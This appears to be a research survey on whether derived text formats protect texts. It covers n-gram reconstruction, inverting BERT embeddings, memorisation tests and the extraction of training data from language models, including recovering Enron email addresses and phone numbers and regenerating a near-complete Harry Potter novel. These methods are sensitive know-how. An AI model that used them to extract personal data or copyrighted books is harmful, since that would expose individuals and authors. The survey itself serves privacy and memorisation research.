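Some research needs the original word order. On a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the models' score fell from 58.2 to 0.4 after random shuffling, where 0 is no better than chance. A shuffled novel is therefore nearly useless for studying how the author builds sentences, though it is suitable for studying topics or sentiment. The TextGrid Repository, a German collection of literary texts, already offers randomly shuffled files, which Iacino and colleagues describe as keeping information about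 the work and its structure.

### Joining overlapping phrases

Many statistical releases count short sequences of words, known as n-grams, instead of single words. These retain some of the order. The sentence "the captain lowered the sails before the storm" has six sequences of three words:

- the captain lowered
- captain lowered the
- lowered the sails
- the sails before
- sails before the
- before the storm

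Each sequence shares two words with the next. "The captain lowered" ends in "captain lowered", and only one other sequence begins with those words. Anyone can therefore rebuild the sentence by joining the overlaps, without a language model or any knowledge of English.

Repeated phrases can make it impossible to recover the order of a text from a list of its short word sequences. In "the captain lowered the sails, the captain lit a lamp, the captain slept", "the captain" occurs three times. Without the commas, the sentence has 11 three-word sequences. A version in which the captain lights the lamp before lowering the sails has the same 11, so the list doesn't determine which came first. Four-word sequences would distinguish the two versions, because "sails the captain lit" occurs only in the original.

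Real books contain thousands of such repetitions. Iacino and colleagues point out that overlapping sequences may determine a text in a small collection but become ambiguous in a large one, where more sequences begin with the same words. If the publisher divides the text into sequences that do not overlap, the user has no shared words for joining them. A language model could still estimate which sequence is likely to follow another, much as it does with shuffled words. It would have fewer pieces to arrange, since each contains three words in the right order.

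Publishers can also leave out rare word sequences. *Derived Text Formats*, from the German research data consortium Text+, gives an example based on five narrative texts by Fontane, listing only three-word sequences that occur at least five times. The list keeps stock phrases such as "gott sei dank" ("thank God"), the most common with 43 occurrences. Most sentences in a novel contain at least one sequence that the author used only once or twice, so the list lacks some of the overlapping sequences needed to rebuild them. This protects the text but makes the list less useful to scholars, who may be more interested in unusual phrases than in common ones.

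A second release of the same book can undo much of the protection. Suppose one team publishes a novel in blocks of 20 words, keeping the blocks in order but shuffling the words within each one, and another team publishes all the novel's three-word sequences. The blocks show roughly where each word belongs, and the sequences show how to join the words within a block. Either release alone might not be enough to restore the book, but together they would probably determine most of it. Iacino and colleagues give a simpler example, in which one release contains the odd-numbered words and another the even-numbered words. A draft standard on derived text formats from DIN, the German standards organisation, has a separate clause on combining formats.

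### The Dead Sea Scrolls concordance

A well-known reconstruction of text from the Dead Sea Scrolls, which are ancient Jewish manuscripts, used word lists and no neural network. For decades, a small team of scholars controlled access to many of the unpublished scrolls. The team had made a concordance, an index of every word in the fragments. According to a Biblical Archaeology Society account that Muffett quotes in *Anyone offering opinions on whether AI reconstruction of text from a bunch*, each word had its own card, which noted where the word appeared and which words stood next to it.

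Only the eight scholars on the team could use the concordance. They had copies privately printed in 1988, and one eventually reached Hebrew Union College in Cincinnati. Marty Abegg, a graduate student, used it to reconstruct the team's transcripts, and the Society published the results in 1991.

A card with a word and its neighbours is much like a three-word sequence, but it also gives the location. In the captain example, the locations would show whether the sails or the lamp came first, which removes the ambiguity that makes it hard to reconstruct a text from n-gram counts. A publisher who releases short phrases with their exact positions has in effect released the text, whatever order the file lists them in.

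### Reversing BERT's embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a piece of text. The smaller standard version of BERT calculates 768 numbers for each token. They depend on the whole passage, so "sails" has different numbers in "he lowered the sails" and "she sails tomorrow". People can't read a novel in this form, but software can use the numbers directly to classify passages or compare authors, so scholars would like to publish novels this way.

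Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021), in *INVBERT*, tested whether text can be recovered from its BERT embeddings. They used BERT to calculate embeddings for texts they already had, then trained a second network to predict the text from the embeddings. This network could then decode embeddings of texts it had never seen. They trained a network because BERT's calculations have no exact inverse, and a 15-token sentence has about 10⁶⁷ possible combinations, too many to try.

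The attack depends on what the publisher releases along with the embeddings. Kugler and colleagues distinguish three scenarios:

| Scenario | What the attacker has besides the embeddings |
|---|---|
| White box | The full encoder (the network that calculates the embeddings), including its weights, and the tokenizer |
| Grey box | Part of the system, such as the tokenizer |
| Black box | Only a way to convert text into embeddings, or some texts with their matching embeddings |

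They built attacks for the grey and black boxes, since an attack that works with less information also works with more. In their grey-box attack, the attacker has the tokenizer and so knows which token each prediction stands for. The second network only has to choose one vocabulary entry for each set of numbers. The black-box attack is harder because the attacker doesn't know how the system splits words into tokens, so the network has to write out the whole sentence.

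The next table shows the share of sentences that each attack restored perfectly when Kugler and colleagues trained and tested it on action stories from a fan fiction website.

| Lines of training text | Grey box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 million | 99.3% | 91.7% |
| 591,000 | 97.7% | 80.5% |
| 59,000 | 79.0% | 40.1% |
| 5,900 | 21.8% | 2.5% |

An attacker who wants to reconstruct a recent novel may have only old books to train on. Kugler and colleagues tested a similar case by training on Project Gutenberg and decoding modern fan fiction. The grey-box attack restored 89% to 91% of sentences perfectly, and the black-box attack 64% to 68%. Many of the remaining sentences had only small errors. In a *Harry Potter* quotation, for instance, a grey-box network with little training data produced "subordinates" instead of "inferiors".

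These rates are far higher than those for shuffled sentences, even though the embeddings look more thoroughly disguised. Each token's embedding still contains nearly all the information needed to identify it, and the tokens are in their original order, so the attack does not require a model that has memorized the book or predicts words well from context.

#### Why the encoder matters

An attacker who has the encoder can produce as much training data as needed by embedding freely available texts. Access through a website is enough, unless the publisher strictly limits the number of queries. If the publisher releases only the embeddings, the attacker needs another source of texts paired with their embeddings.

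An attacker could get training text by buying some of the books. A novel of 100,000 words has around 6,700 sentences, roughly the smallest amount of training text in the table, with which the black-box attack restored only 2.5% of sentences. With about ten times as much text, which ten novels from the same collection would provide, it restored 40.1%. The cost of the books would hardly be an obstacle for a large collection, but the attacker would first have to match each sentence to its embeddings, which Kugler and colleagues consider the main difficulty.

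Keeping the encoder secret also fails if it is a public model like BERT, because the attacker can download a copy. Even if the publisher doesn't name the model, the embeddings can reveal it. Kugler and colleagues report that Song and Raghunathan had earlier identified, with 100% accuracy, which of eight models had produced an embedding. A private encoder would be safer, but it would make the release much less useful because scholars could not calculate embeddings for other texts to compare with it.

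Kugler and colleagues suggest that publishers might shuffle the embeddings, delete some of them or add noise, but they did not test these measures. Shuffling alone probably wouldn't stop the grey-box attack from recovering the words, because the attack decodes each token separately. An attacker may even be able to use the embeddings to help put the words back in order, because BERT includes each token's position in its calculations. Noise might work better, but enough noise to hide the words could also hide what scholars want to study.

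### The formats compared

The tests in the table below used different texts and measures, so small differences between the rows mean little. The entries for word counts and three-word sequences come from the calculations above.

| Format | What it keeps | What could be recovered | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts for a whole novel | Each word and its frequency | Too little information to determine the text | None; theoretical limit |
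| Seven shuffled tokens after readable text | The tokens and the text before them | True order ranked first 83% of the time | GPT-2 scored every order (Malkin and colleagues) |
| Shuffled Wikipedia sentences of 20–29 words | All words of each sentence | BLEU score of 51.9 | Search with GPT-2 (Malkin and colleagues) |
| Shuffled sentences averaging 47 words | All words of each sentence | 1% of sentences exactly | GPT-2 trained on scrambled text (Mohammadi and colleagues) |
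| Derived text formats made from whole texts | Depends on the format | Mixed, mostly poor results | Further training of a large language model (Du and colleagues) |
| Complete list of three-word sequences | Each word with its neighbours | A short sentence completely; order ambiguous where phrases repeat | Joining the overlaps |
| Concordance of the Dead Sea Scrolls | Each word, its neighbours and its location | The team's unpublished transcripts | Abegg's reconstruction, without a language model (Muffett) |
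| BERT embeddings, tokenizer known | Numbers for each token, in order | 89% to 91% of fan fiction sentences exactly | Network trained on old books (Kugler and colleagues) |
| BERT embeddings, tokenizer unknown | Numbers for each token, in order | 64% to 68% of fan fiction sentences exactly | Network trained on old books (Kugler and colleagues) |

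## Memorisation in masked models and fill-in-the-blank tests for it

A novel's word counts may be enough to identify the book, even though they do not determine its text. A model that stored the novel during training could then reproduce parts of it, however thoroughly the publisher shuffled the words. Researchers often test for this memorisation by hiding words from a book and having a model restore them. They must then determine whether a correct answer came from memory or from the context.

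### Inferred or remembered

An invented example is "The captain lowered the sails before the storm, went below and fed the tortoise." Many models that had not trained on this sentence could restore "storm", but hardly any could restore "tortoise", because it is an unlikely word in this context.

Suppose a model that had never seen a sentence would restore "storm" 60% of the time and "tortoise" 0.1% of the time, while a model that had memorised it would restore either word 95% of the time. If we initially put the probability of memorisation at 10%, we should raise it to only 15% if the model restores "storm", but to 99% if it restores "tortoise". The usual measure of how hard a word is to guess is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. For the model that had never seen the sentence, "storm" has a surprisal of 0.7 bits and "tortoise" about 10 bits.

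In practice, nobody knows the 60% and the 0.1%. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) treats memorisation as the difference that training on a text makes to a model's ability to predict it. Measuring this exactly would require a second copy of the model trained on everything except that text. A negative control can serve as a substitute and takes less compute.

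One kind of control tests the same model before and after it trains on the text. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, hid hard-to-guess words in a set of science questions published after GPT-3.5's training data ended. GPT-3.5 restored 17% of the words before the researchers trained it on the questions and 90% afterwards. Comparing the two figures avoids crediting the whole 90% to memory.

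Another baseline is a similar model trained on different data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo, an open autoregressive model, the beginnings of passages from its training data, using a sample that favoured often-repeated passages. The version with 1.3 billion parameters wrote the next 50 tokens exactly in 40% of cases. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on another collection of web pages, did so in about 6%, mostly for number sequences and stock phrases, so most of the 40% came from memorisation.

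### Early tests on masked models

Carlini and colleagues also tested T5, a family of Google models trained to restore a missing 15% of each text. They counted a sequence as memorised only if the model restored every missing token, for example all 30 in a sequence of 200. Among sequences that appeared 100 times in the training data, the T5 model with 3 billion parameters had memorised 3.5%, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size.

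The two figures are hard to compare because the models were trained on different data, and GPT-Neo had to write 50 consecutive tokens while T5 had to fill scattered gaps. The all-or-nothing scoring also hides partial success. If T5's errors were independent, it could restore 89% of the missing tokens and still get only 3.5% of the sequences completely right.

Some of T5's successes may not have involved memory. Sequences that appeared 138 to 158 times scored higher than those that appeared 159 to 196 times, the opposite of what would be expected if repetition alone drove memorisation. The researchers found that most sequences in the higher-scoring group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

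*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models memorised a given share of their training data in fewer steps, whether they were trained to fill gaps or to predict the next token. Results for a small model like BERT may therefore understate how much a larger masked model would remember.

The best-known test on BERT concerned medical privacy. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on hospital notes in which they had put made-up names where the hospital had removed the real ones. They gave the model sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with" followed by a gap, and ranked possible illnesses by how well they fitted. The score was the chance that an illness the patient had would rank above one the patient did not have, so random guessing would score 0.5.

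The standard-sized model scored 0.61, while ranking the illnesses by how common they were, without a language model, scored 0.93. The model could not reliably recognise patients' names either. A classifier that used its output to tell which names had appeared in the notes scored 0.508, compared with 0.498 for an ordinary BERT that had never been trained on the notes.

These results are only mildly reassuring for publishers. A patient's surname appeared in just 0.3% of sentences in the notes, whereas a novel repeats its characters' names throughout. Lehman and colleagues also mostly used sentences they had written themselves. Someone with a partly blanked-out novel has the original words around each gap, which are a much better cue for recovering memorised text.

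### Why hiding random tokens may leave less verbatim memory

An autoregressive model predicts every token of a passage from the same preceding tokens each time the passage appears in training, and reproducing the passage later takes the same series of predictions. BERT predicts only the 15% of tokens that the training program selects. Even if the program makes a new random selection each time, it never selects about 44% of the tokens in a passage that appears five times.

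Masked diffusion training picks new gaps each time it uses a passage. A passage of 100 tokens has about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of exactly 15 gaps, so the model almost never trains on the same set twice. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) describes this training as practice on a vast number of token orders, including left to right. That variety may help a model learn general patterns, but it provides less practice at any particular order. BERT's training can be less varied, because the program may prepare a few sets of gaps in advance and reuse them. Lehman and colleagues used three sets per passage.

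Skipping some tokens in training can greatly reduce memorisation in autoregressive models. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, the model memorised 84 of the articles word for word. With the goldfish loss, which never trains the model to predict about a quarter of the tokens, it memorised none.

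The goldfish loss skips the same tokens every time a passage appears. Hans and colleagues warn that if the skipped tokens changed each time, the model would eventually learn the whole passage. Masked diffusion training does vary the tokens it masks. Even if it masked only 15% of them each time, the chance that a particular token had never been masked after 100 appearances would be less than one in ten million. With just three fixed masks, about 61% of the tokens would never be masked, however often the passage appeared. Random masking therefore probably slows memorisation without preventing it, at least when the masks keep changing.

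Some developers now use the goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a mild version that skips 2% of tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the same setting on books from Project Gutenberg. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most of the test passages, while models with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. A publisher cannot rely on this protection because an attacker can choose a model that lacks it.

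### Masked diffusion models

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, made a fairer comparison than the one between T5 and GPT-Neo. They trained a masked diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data in the same way. They then trained both on public emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and tested them on 3,000 passages that led up to an email address. The autoregressive model had at least a 50% chance of producing the exact address within 10,000 attempts for 213 passages, compared with 16 for the diffusion model.

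The number of rounds greatly affected the count, which fell from 16 to 0 when the diffusion model filled the whole address in a single pass. For LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, the count was 9 with a single pass and 179 with one token at a time. Someone who tests a diffusion model at its fastest setting could easily conclude that it has memorised almost nothing.

Luo and colleagues suggest that random masking makes it harder to learn long unbroken stretches of text. But they gave the models only the text before each address, which suits autoregressive models. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, gave the models the text on both sides. They trained LLaDA and Dream five times over on 10,000 Enron messages, then blanked out only the addresses or phone numbers. The table shows how many each model restored exactly.

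| Model and missing item | Before training on the emails | After training on the emails |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, email addresses | 1.4% | 40.5% |
| LLaDA, phone numbers | 0.3% | 28.9% |
| Dream, email addresses | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Dream, phone numbers | 0.1% | 35.8% |

This is much closer to the situation of someone with a partly withheld text, and the results are far worse for privacy than those for BERT. Wang and Asokan cite three earlier studies that could not reliably recover personal details from BERT.

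Their conclusion that the models recovered genuine training text is probably right, but the control is imperfect. A model trained on Enron's emails also learns how the company formed its addresses, so it could work out an address that was not in its training data if the sender's name appeared elsewhere in the message. A stricter control would use Enron messages left out of the training. Phone numbers are better evidence, since the digits can't be worked out from a name. Luo and colleagues' own control has a similar weakness, because it compared the Enron emails with a collection of spam, which a model trained on office correspondence would predict less well even if it had memorised nothing.

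An attacker can also use an autoregressive model to fill gaps from memory. LLaMA-2, which is similar in size to the diffusion model, restored 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone. When Wang and Asokan generated 16 candidates for each gap and kept the one that best fitted the text after it, the figure rose to 49.9%.

Models also recall memorised text more easily when more of the surrounding text is visible. In Carlini and colleagues' test, a 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages exactly with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. For diffusion models, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that signs of memorisation were clearest when few tokens were missing. A corpus like COCA, which leaves 95% of the text in place, therefore provides almost ideal cues for a model trained on the same books.

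### The name cloze

Researchers can rarely check whether a commercial model trained on a particular book, because companies seldom publish their training data. Chang, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, designed a test that needs only the model's answers. They chose 100 passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage was 40 to 60 tokens long and contained one character's name and, as far as their software could tell, no other names. They hid the name and asked the model to fill it in.

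In one example, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to the farm with baskets of seed-yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly named the man as "Okonkwo". One of the researchers tried the test without looking anything up and got none of the names right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would have been right 0.6% of the time.

| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | BERT |
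|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% | 0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% | 0% |
| *Frankenstein* | 65% | 19% | 0% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 62% | 13% | 0% |
| *Moby Dick* | 59% | 22% | 0% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% | 0% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% | 13% |

GPT-4's scores averaged 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only about 3% on bestsellers and on Pulitzer nominees.

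BERT's result for *Fifty Shades of Grey* is the clearest sign that a small masked model can memorise a book. Chang and colleagues found the novel in a public copy of BookCorpus, the collection of supposedly unpublished books that BERT was trained on. BERT's scores of zero are less informative, because its answers weren't restricted to names. The table also includes all three novels from the hashed-word test. BERT shows no sign of having memorised them, but the hashed-word test used ModernBERT, which was trained on far more text.

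GPT-4 scored higher on books that are quoted more often online. Chang and colleagues searched the web for ten-word phrases from each book. For books published before 1928, the rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). For later books it was 0.37. Phrases from the first *Harry Potter* book averaged 3,074 results each. Many of the copyrighted phrases appeared on review sites and in study guides as well as in full copies. The researchers suspect that popularity explains both the quotations and the memorisation, because popular books also appear more often in training data.

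### Knowing the book without knowing the sentence

A model could learn some of a book's sentences without training on the whole book if they are widely quoted on the web. In *Remember to Forget*, Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) examined this with OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and hundreds of intermediate versions. They ran the name cloze on 14 of these versions, using passages from four novels.

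Accuracy on the out-of-copyright novels *Pride and Prejudice* and *The Mysteries of Udolpho* jumped near the end of training, where the developers had placed collections of literature, so the model had probably just reached the full texts. Accuracy on the in-copyright books *The Silmarillion* and *The Chosen* did not jump. The model could already restore a name from *The Silmarillion* early in training, and its accuracy on both books changed only gradually. Zhang and colleagues conclude that scattered excerpts can lead to some memorisation, so a good score does not prove that the developer used the full book.

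The evidence from OLMo is thin. The researchers could not match the intermediate versions to particular parts of the data, and the model restored fewer than 0.3% of names on average, so a few answers could change the result for any one novel. The objection is still hard to dismiss, given how many quotations Chang and colleagues found. Testing books that are not freely available is one way around it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) used a different test on 34 O'Reilly technical books, including chapters behind a paywall. GPT-4o scored 0.82 on the paywalled text, where 0.5 is chance, but the margin of error is wide because there were so few books.

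For someone trying to fill a gap, it matters whether the model has memorised the sentence, but not whether the sentence came from a novel or a review. A correct answer can also come from guessing. Somebody who has read *Things Fall Apart* might recognise the seed-yams and guess Okonkwo, the main character, without recalling the passage. Zhang and colleagues found that the main character was the right answer in 29% of the English passages. Some passages also contained words that identified the book, such as "Muggles", or names that the software had missed, such as "Voldemort".

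ChatGPT's mistakes on *The Silmarillion* suggest that it guessed in this way. The right answer was "Melkor" eight times, and ChatGPT never gave it. It answered "Aragorn", a major character in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, four times and was wrong each time.

*OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by translating passages from 20 English novels into six languages in which the books had never been published, including Yoruba and Tahitian. No model could have memorised these translations, but GPT-4o still identified the book and author 69% of the time and restored 6% of the hidden names. The researchers balanced the names so that a model could not do well by always answering "Alice", a strategy that may have helped GPT-4 in the earlier test.

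*OWL* also suggests that shuffling gives publishers little protection. Shuffling the words of published translations reduced the models' accuracy at identifying the book by only 7%. Recognising a book falls far short of reciting it, but a model must recognise the book before it can use anything it remembers from it.

### Choosing the words that are hardest to infer

Many passages contain no names, and other words can also be hard to guess. Ravichander and colleagues therefore choose words by their surprisal. The model under test may have memorised the passage, so they measure surprisal with BERT, which is small and has probably memorised less. They choose words that BERT gives a low probability or ranks below many other words.

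The probability and rank criteria can disagree. If BERT gave "caught" 95% and "taken" 4% before "off guard", "taken" would have a low probability but still rank second. A model could easily predict "taken" without having memorised anything, so the rank criterion helps avoid mistaking such a prediction for memorisation.

The researchers hide one chosen word in a passage at a time and have the model fill the gap. They count a passage as memorised if the model restores at least two of the words. In the main test, about half of the 8,000 excerpts came from popular books that the models had probably memorised. The other half, the negative control, came from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended.

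The table shows precision, the share of excerpts counted as memorised that came from the popular books. Recall, in brackets, is the share of excerpts from the popular books that the test counted as memorised. For comparison, the researchers had each model continue an excerpt from its first 50 words.

| Model | Continuing the excerpt | Hidden names | Hidden words with a low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
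| GPT-4 | 57% (64%) | 82% (75%) | 82% (62%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% (70%) | 83% (47%) | 76% (12%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 53% (35%) | 76% (30%) | 65% (9%) |

Having the models continue the text revealed very little, as its precision was little better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Having them fill in hidden words worked much better, at least for GPT-4. Even so, about 18% of the excerpts that this test classified as memorised by GPT-4 came from books it could not have trained on, so it must have inferred at least two supposedly surprising words in each.

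A word to which BERT gives a low probability may still be easy to guess for a model with more knowledge of the world. Ravichander and colleagues therefore have small chat models fill the gaps first, and drop any word those models get right. On the science questions, this filter cut GPT-3.5's score before training from 17% to 7%, while the score after training fell only from 90% to 85%. BERT can also make the opposite error. If it has memorised part of *Fifty Shades of Grey*, it will give some of the novel's unusual words a high probability, and the test will leave them out.

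The control is also imperfect, because books from 2023 differ from older bestsellers in age and fame, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups. An unpublished text by a similar author would be a better control. Zhang and colleagues tried something like this with a novelist's unpublished draft, machine-translated from Chinese. They gave ChatGPT ten tokens and counted how many of the next ten it got right. It scored 0.5% on the draft and at least 3.8% on four published novels. But a machine-translated novel may be harder to predict than one written in English, which would exaggerate the difference.

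### From single words to whole passages

In a successful name cloze, a model restores one word from 40 or more surrounding tokens. Someone who wants to recover a page has to restore hundreds of words, many of them next to other missing words. To measure how much this matters, Wang and Asokan trained LLaDA on a general collection of text and tested it on 100-token passages from that collection. They always left 50 tokens visible but varied where in the passage those tokens were.

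| Visible tokens | Missing tokens restored | Passages restored completely |
|---|---|---|
| The first 50 | 5.1% | 0.18% |
| The first 25 and the last 25 | 8.3% | 0.41% |
| 50 at random | 56.2% | 0.37% |

When the gaps were scattered, LLaDA restored more than half of the missing tokens but fewer than one passage in 200 in full. Wang and Asokan attribute the high share of restored tokens mainly to context from the visible tokens, not to memory. When the 50 missing tokens formed a single block in the middle, the share restored fell to 8.3%, although the model had trained on every passage five times.

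Small errors also add up over a long passage. In an example from Hans and colleagues, a model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time has a 77% chance of reproducing 256 tokens without a mistake. If its accuracy on every third token drops to 95%, that chance falls to about 1%. Over 16 tokens, the same change lowers the chance only from 98% to 75%. A model could therefore do very well on single words, and quite well on COCA's ten-word gaps, without being able to write out a page.

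A poor score on single words does not rule out that a model can reproduce parts of a book, either. Chang and colleagues sampled 100 short passages per novel, which could easily miss a famous opening that the model has memorised. Ravichander and colleagues found that each of their methods identified memorised excerpts that the others missed, including some found only by having the model continue the text. To find out how much of a book a model can reproduce, researchers have to test long passages directly, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does.

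## Extraction of whole books from language models

To measure how much of a book's wording a model has stored, researchers give it a piece of the book and check whether it continues with the author's exact words. Getting a model to output memorised text this way is called extraction. A model can store a passage that nobody manages to extract.

### The probability of the next 50 tokens

The usual test is to give an autoregressive model 50 consecutive tokens from a book and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50, which is about 37 words. Researchers treat this as the minimum length because a model is extremely unlikely to produce that many words of an unfamiliar text in the right order by chance.

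In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the answer is yes or no. In ordinary use, though, software usually picks at random among the likely tokens, and the same prompt can produce the exact passage once and a different one the next time. Probabilistic extraction measures how often the exact passage would appear. For a passage of tokens z₁ to z₁₀₀, the probability is

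p = P(z₅₁ | z₁ … z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁ … z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁ … z₉₉)

Researchers don't need to generate any text to calculate the probability that a model will reproduce the last 50 tokens of a passage when given the tokens before them. They run the whole passage through the model once and multiply together the probabilities it assigns to those 50 tokens. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so they mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download.

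The product of the token probabilities, p, is tiny unless nearly all of them are close to 1. A model that gives each true token a 90% probability has a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* counts a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. That requires an average probability of about 87% per token. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 1 had a p of 35%, so generating the passage would take about three attempts on average.

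### Two hundred books and fourteen models

The researchers tested 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked half at random, and the other half included popular books and works by authors who had sued Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They calculated coverage, the share of the book that falls within the second half of at least one extracted passage.

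Most of the 14 models had memorised hardly anything of most of the books, but some models had memorised large parts of some books. The table shows the coverage of two novels at minimum probabilities of 1%, 10% and 50%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
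| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models were trained on both books, so having a book in the training data does not mean the model will memorise it. Because memorisation varies between books, a publisher can learn very little about a particular book from a model's low average. Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% threshold on only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

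Models of similar size also differ in how much of a book they memorise. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model. Larger models generally memorised more than smaller ones, and newer versions of Llama usually memorised more of a given book than older versions of the same size.

How much of a book can be extracted can depend on how much of its text the model is given as context. With 50 tokens of context, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. With 800 tokens, it covered nearly 80%. Longer context did not have this effect on every book, and some passages could not be extracted at any context length.

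The researchers used two negative controls. First, they tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It reproduced only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Second, they tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, the most likely of some 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, excluding the copyright notice and popular quotes. Because this is so far below the 0.1% threshold, the threshold almost certainly misses a lot of memorised text.

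### One novel from its first words

The 50-token test requires half of the book as prompts, so it isn't a practical way to copy one. But the probabilities for *Harry Potter* were so high that the researchers tried giving Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and having it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step (eight in this case). The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program added the next chapter heading and continued.

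The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1 when the researchers compared the two texts word by word. The novel has about 77,000 words, so roughly 600 of them differ. Most of the differences are in formatting or spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum", though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

This is surprising because errors add up quickly over a long text. The model wrote the book in about 2,000 steps of 50 tokens. If it had a 99% chance of following the text correctly at each step and could never recover from a mistake, its chance of reaching the end would be about two in a billion. It evidently did recover, probably because the program kept up to 3,000 tokens of earlier output in the model's context, nearly all of it correct.

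The researchers call this result an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. It still shows that language models can store more than general patterns of language.

### Almost exact copies

An exact-match test misses a passage that a model reproduces with one changed comma. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts continuations that differ slightly from the original, for example by at most five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens out of 50. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of producing an exact or near-exact copy was at least 35.8%. When the model always picked the most likely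 token, it wrote one of the inexact versions, so an exact-match test of that output would have found no match.

Adding up the probabilities of all the near copies is hard because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to change just one or two of the 50 tokens. Generating random outputs and counting the close ones works, but a reliable estimate can take about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper, Lemley and their co-authors use a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The search may miss some near copies, so the total is a lower bound, but it takes only about as much computation as generating 20 outputs.

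On Wikipedia, this method raised the share of extractable passages for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The model had a more than 85% chance of reproducing a few passages nearly verbatim, even though it would never have reproduced them exactly. The difference between an exact copy and a near copy is usually small for a reader, since a 50-token passage with five wrong tokens is still 90% correct.

### Separating memory from prediction

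The 50-token standard is a rule of thumb. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how well it works in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, which were too recent to be in its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the passage exactly.

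| Length of the continuation | Passages in the training data | Passages too recent to be in it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

With ten tokens, the model succeeded on unseen text about a quarter as often as on training text, so a test without this comparison would have considerably overstated memorisation. With 50 tokens, the model succeeded only once on supposedly unseen text, and that passage was later found to be in the training data.

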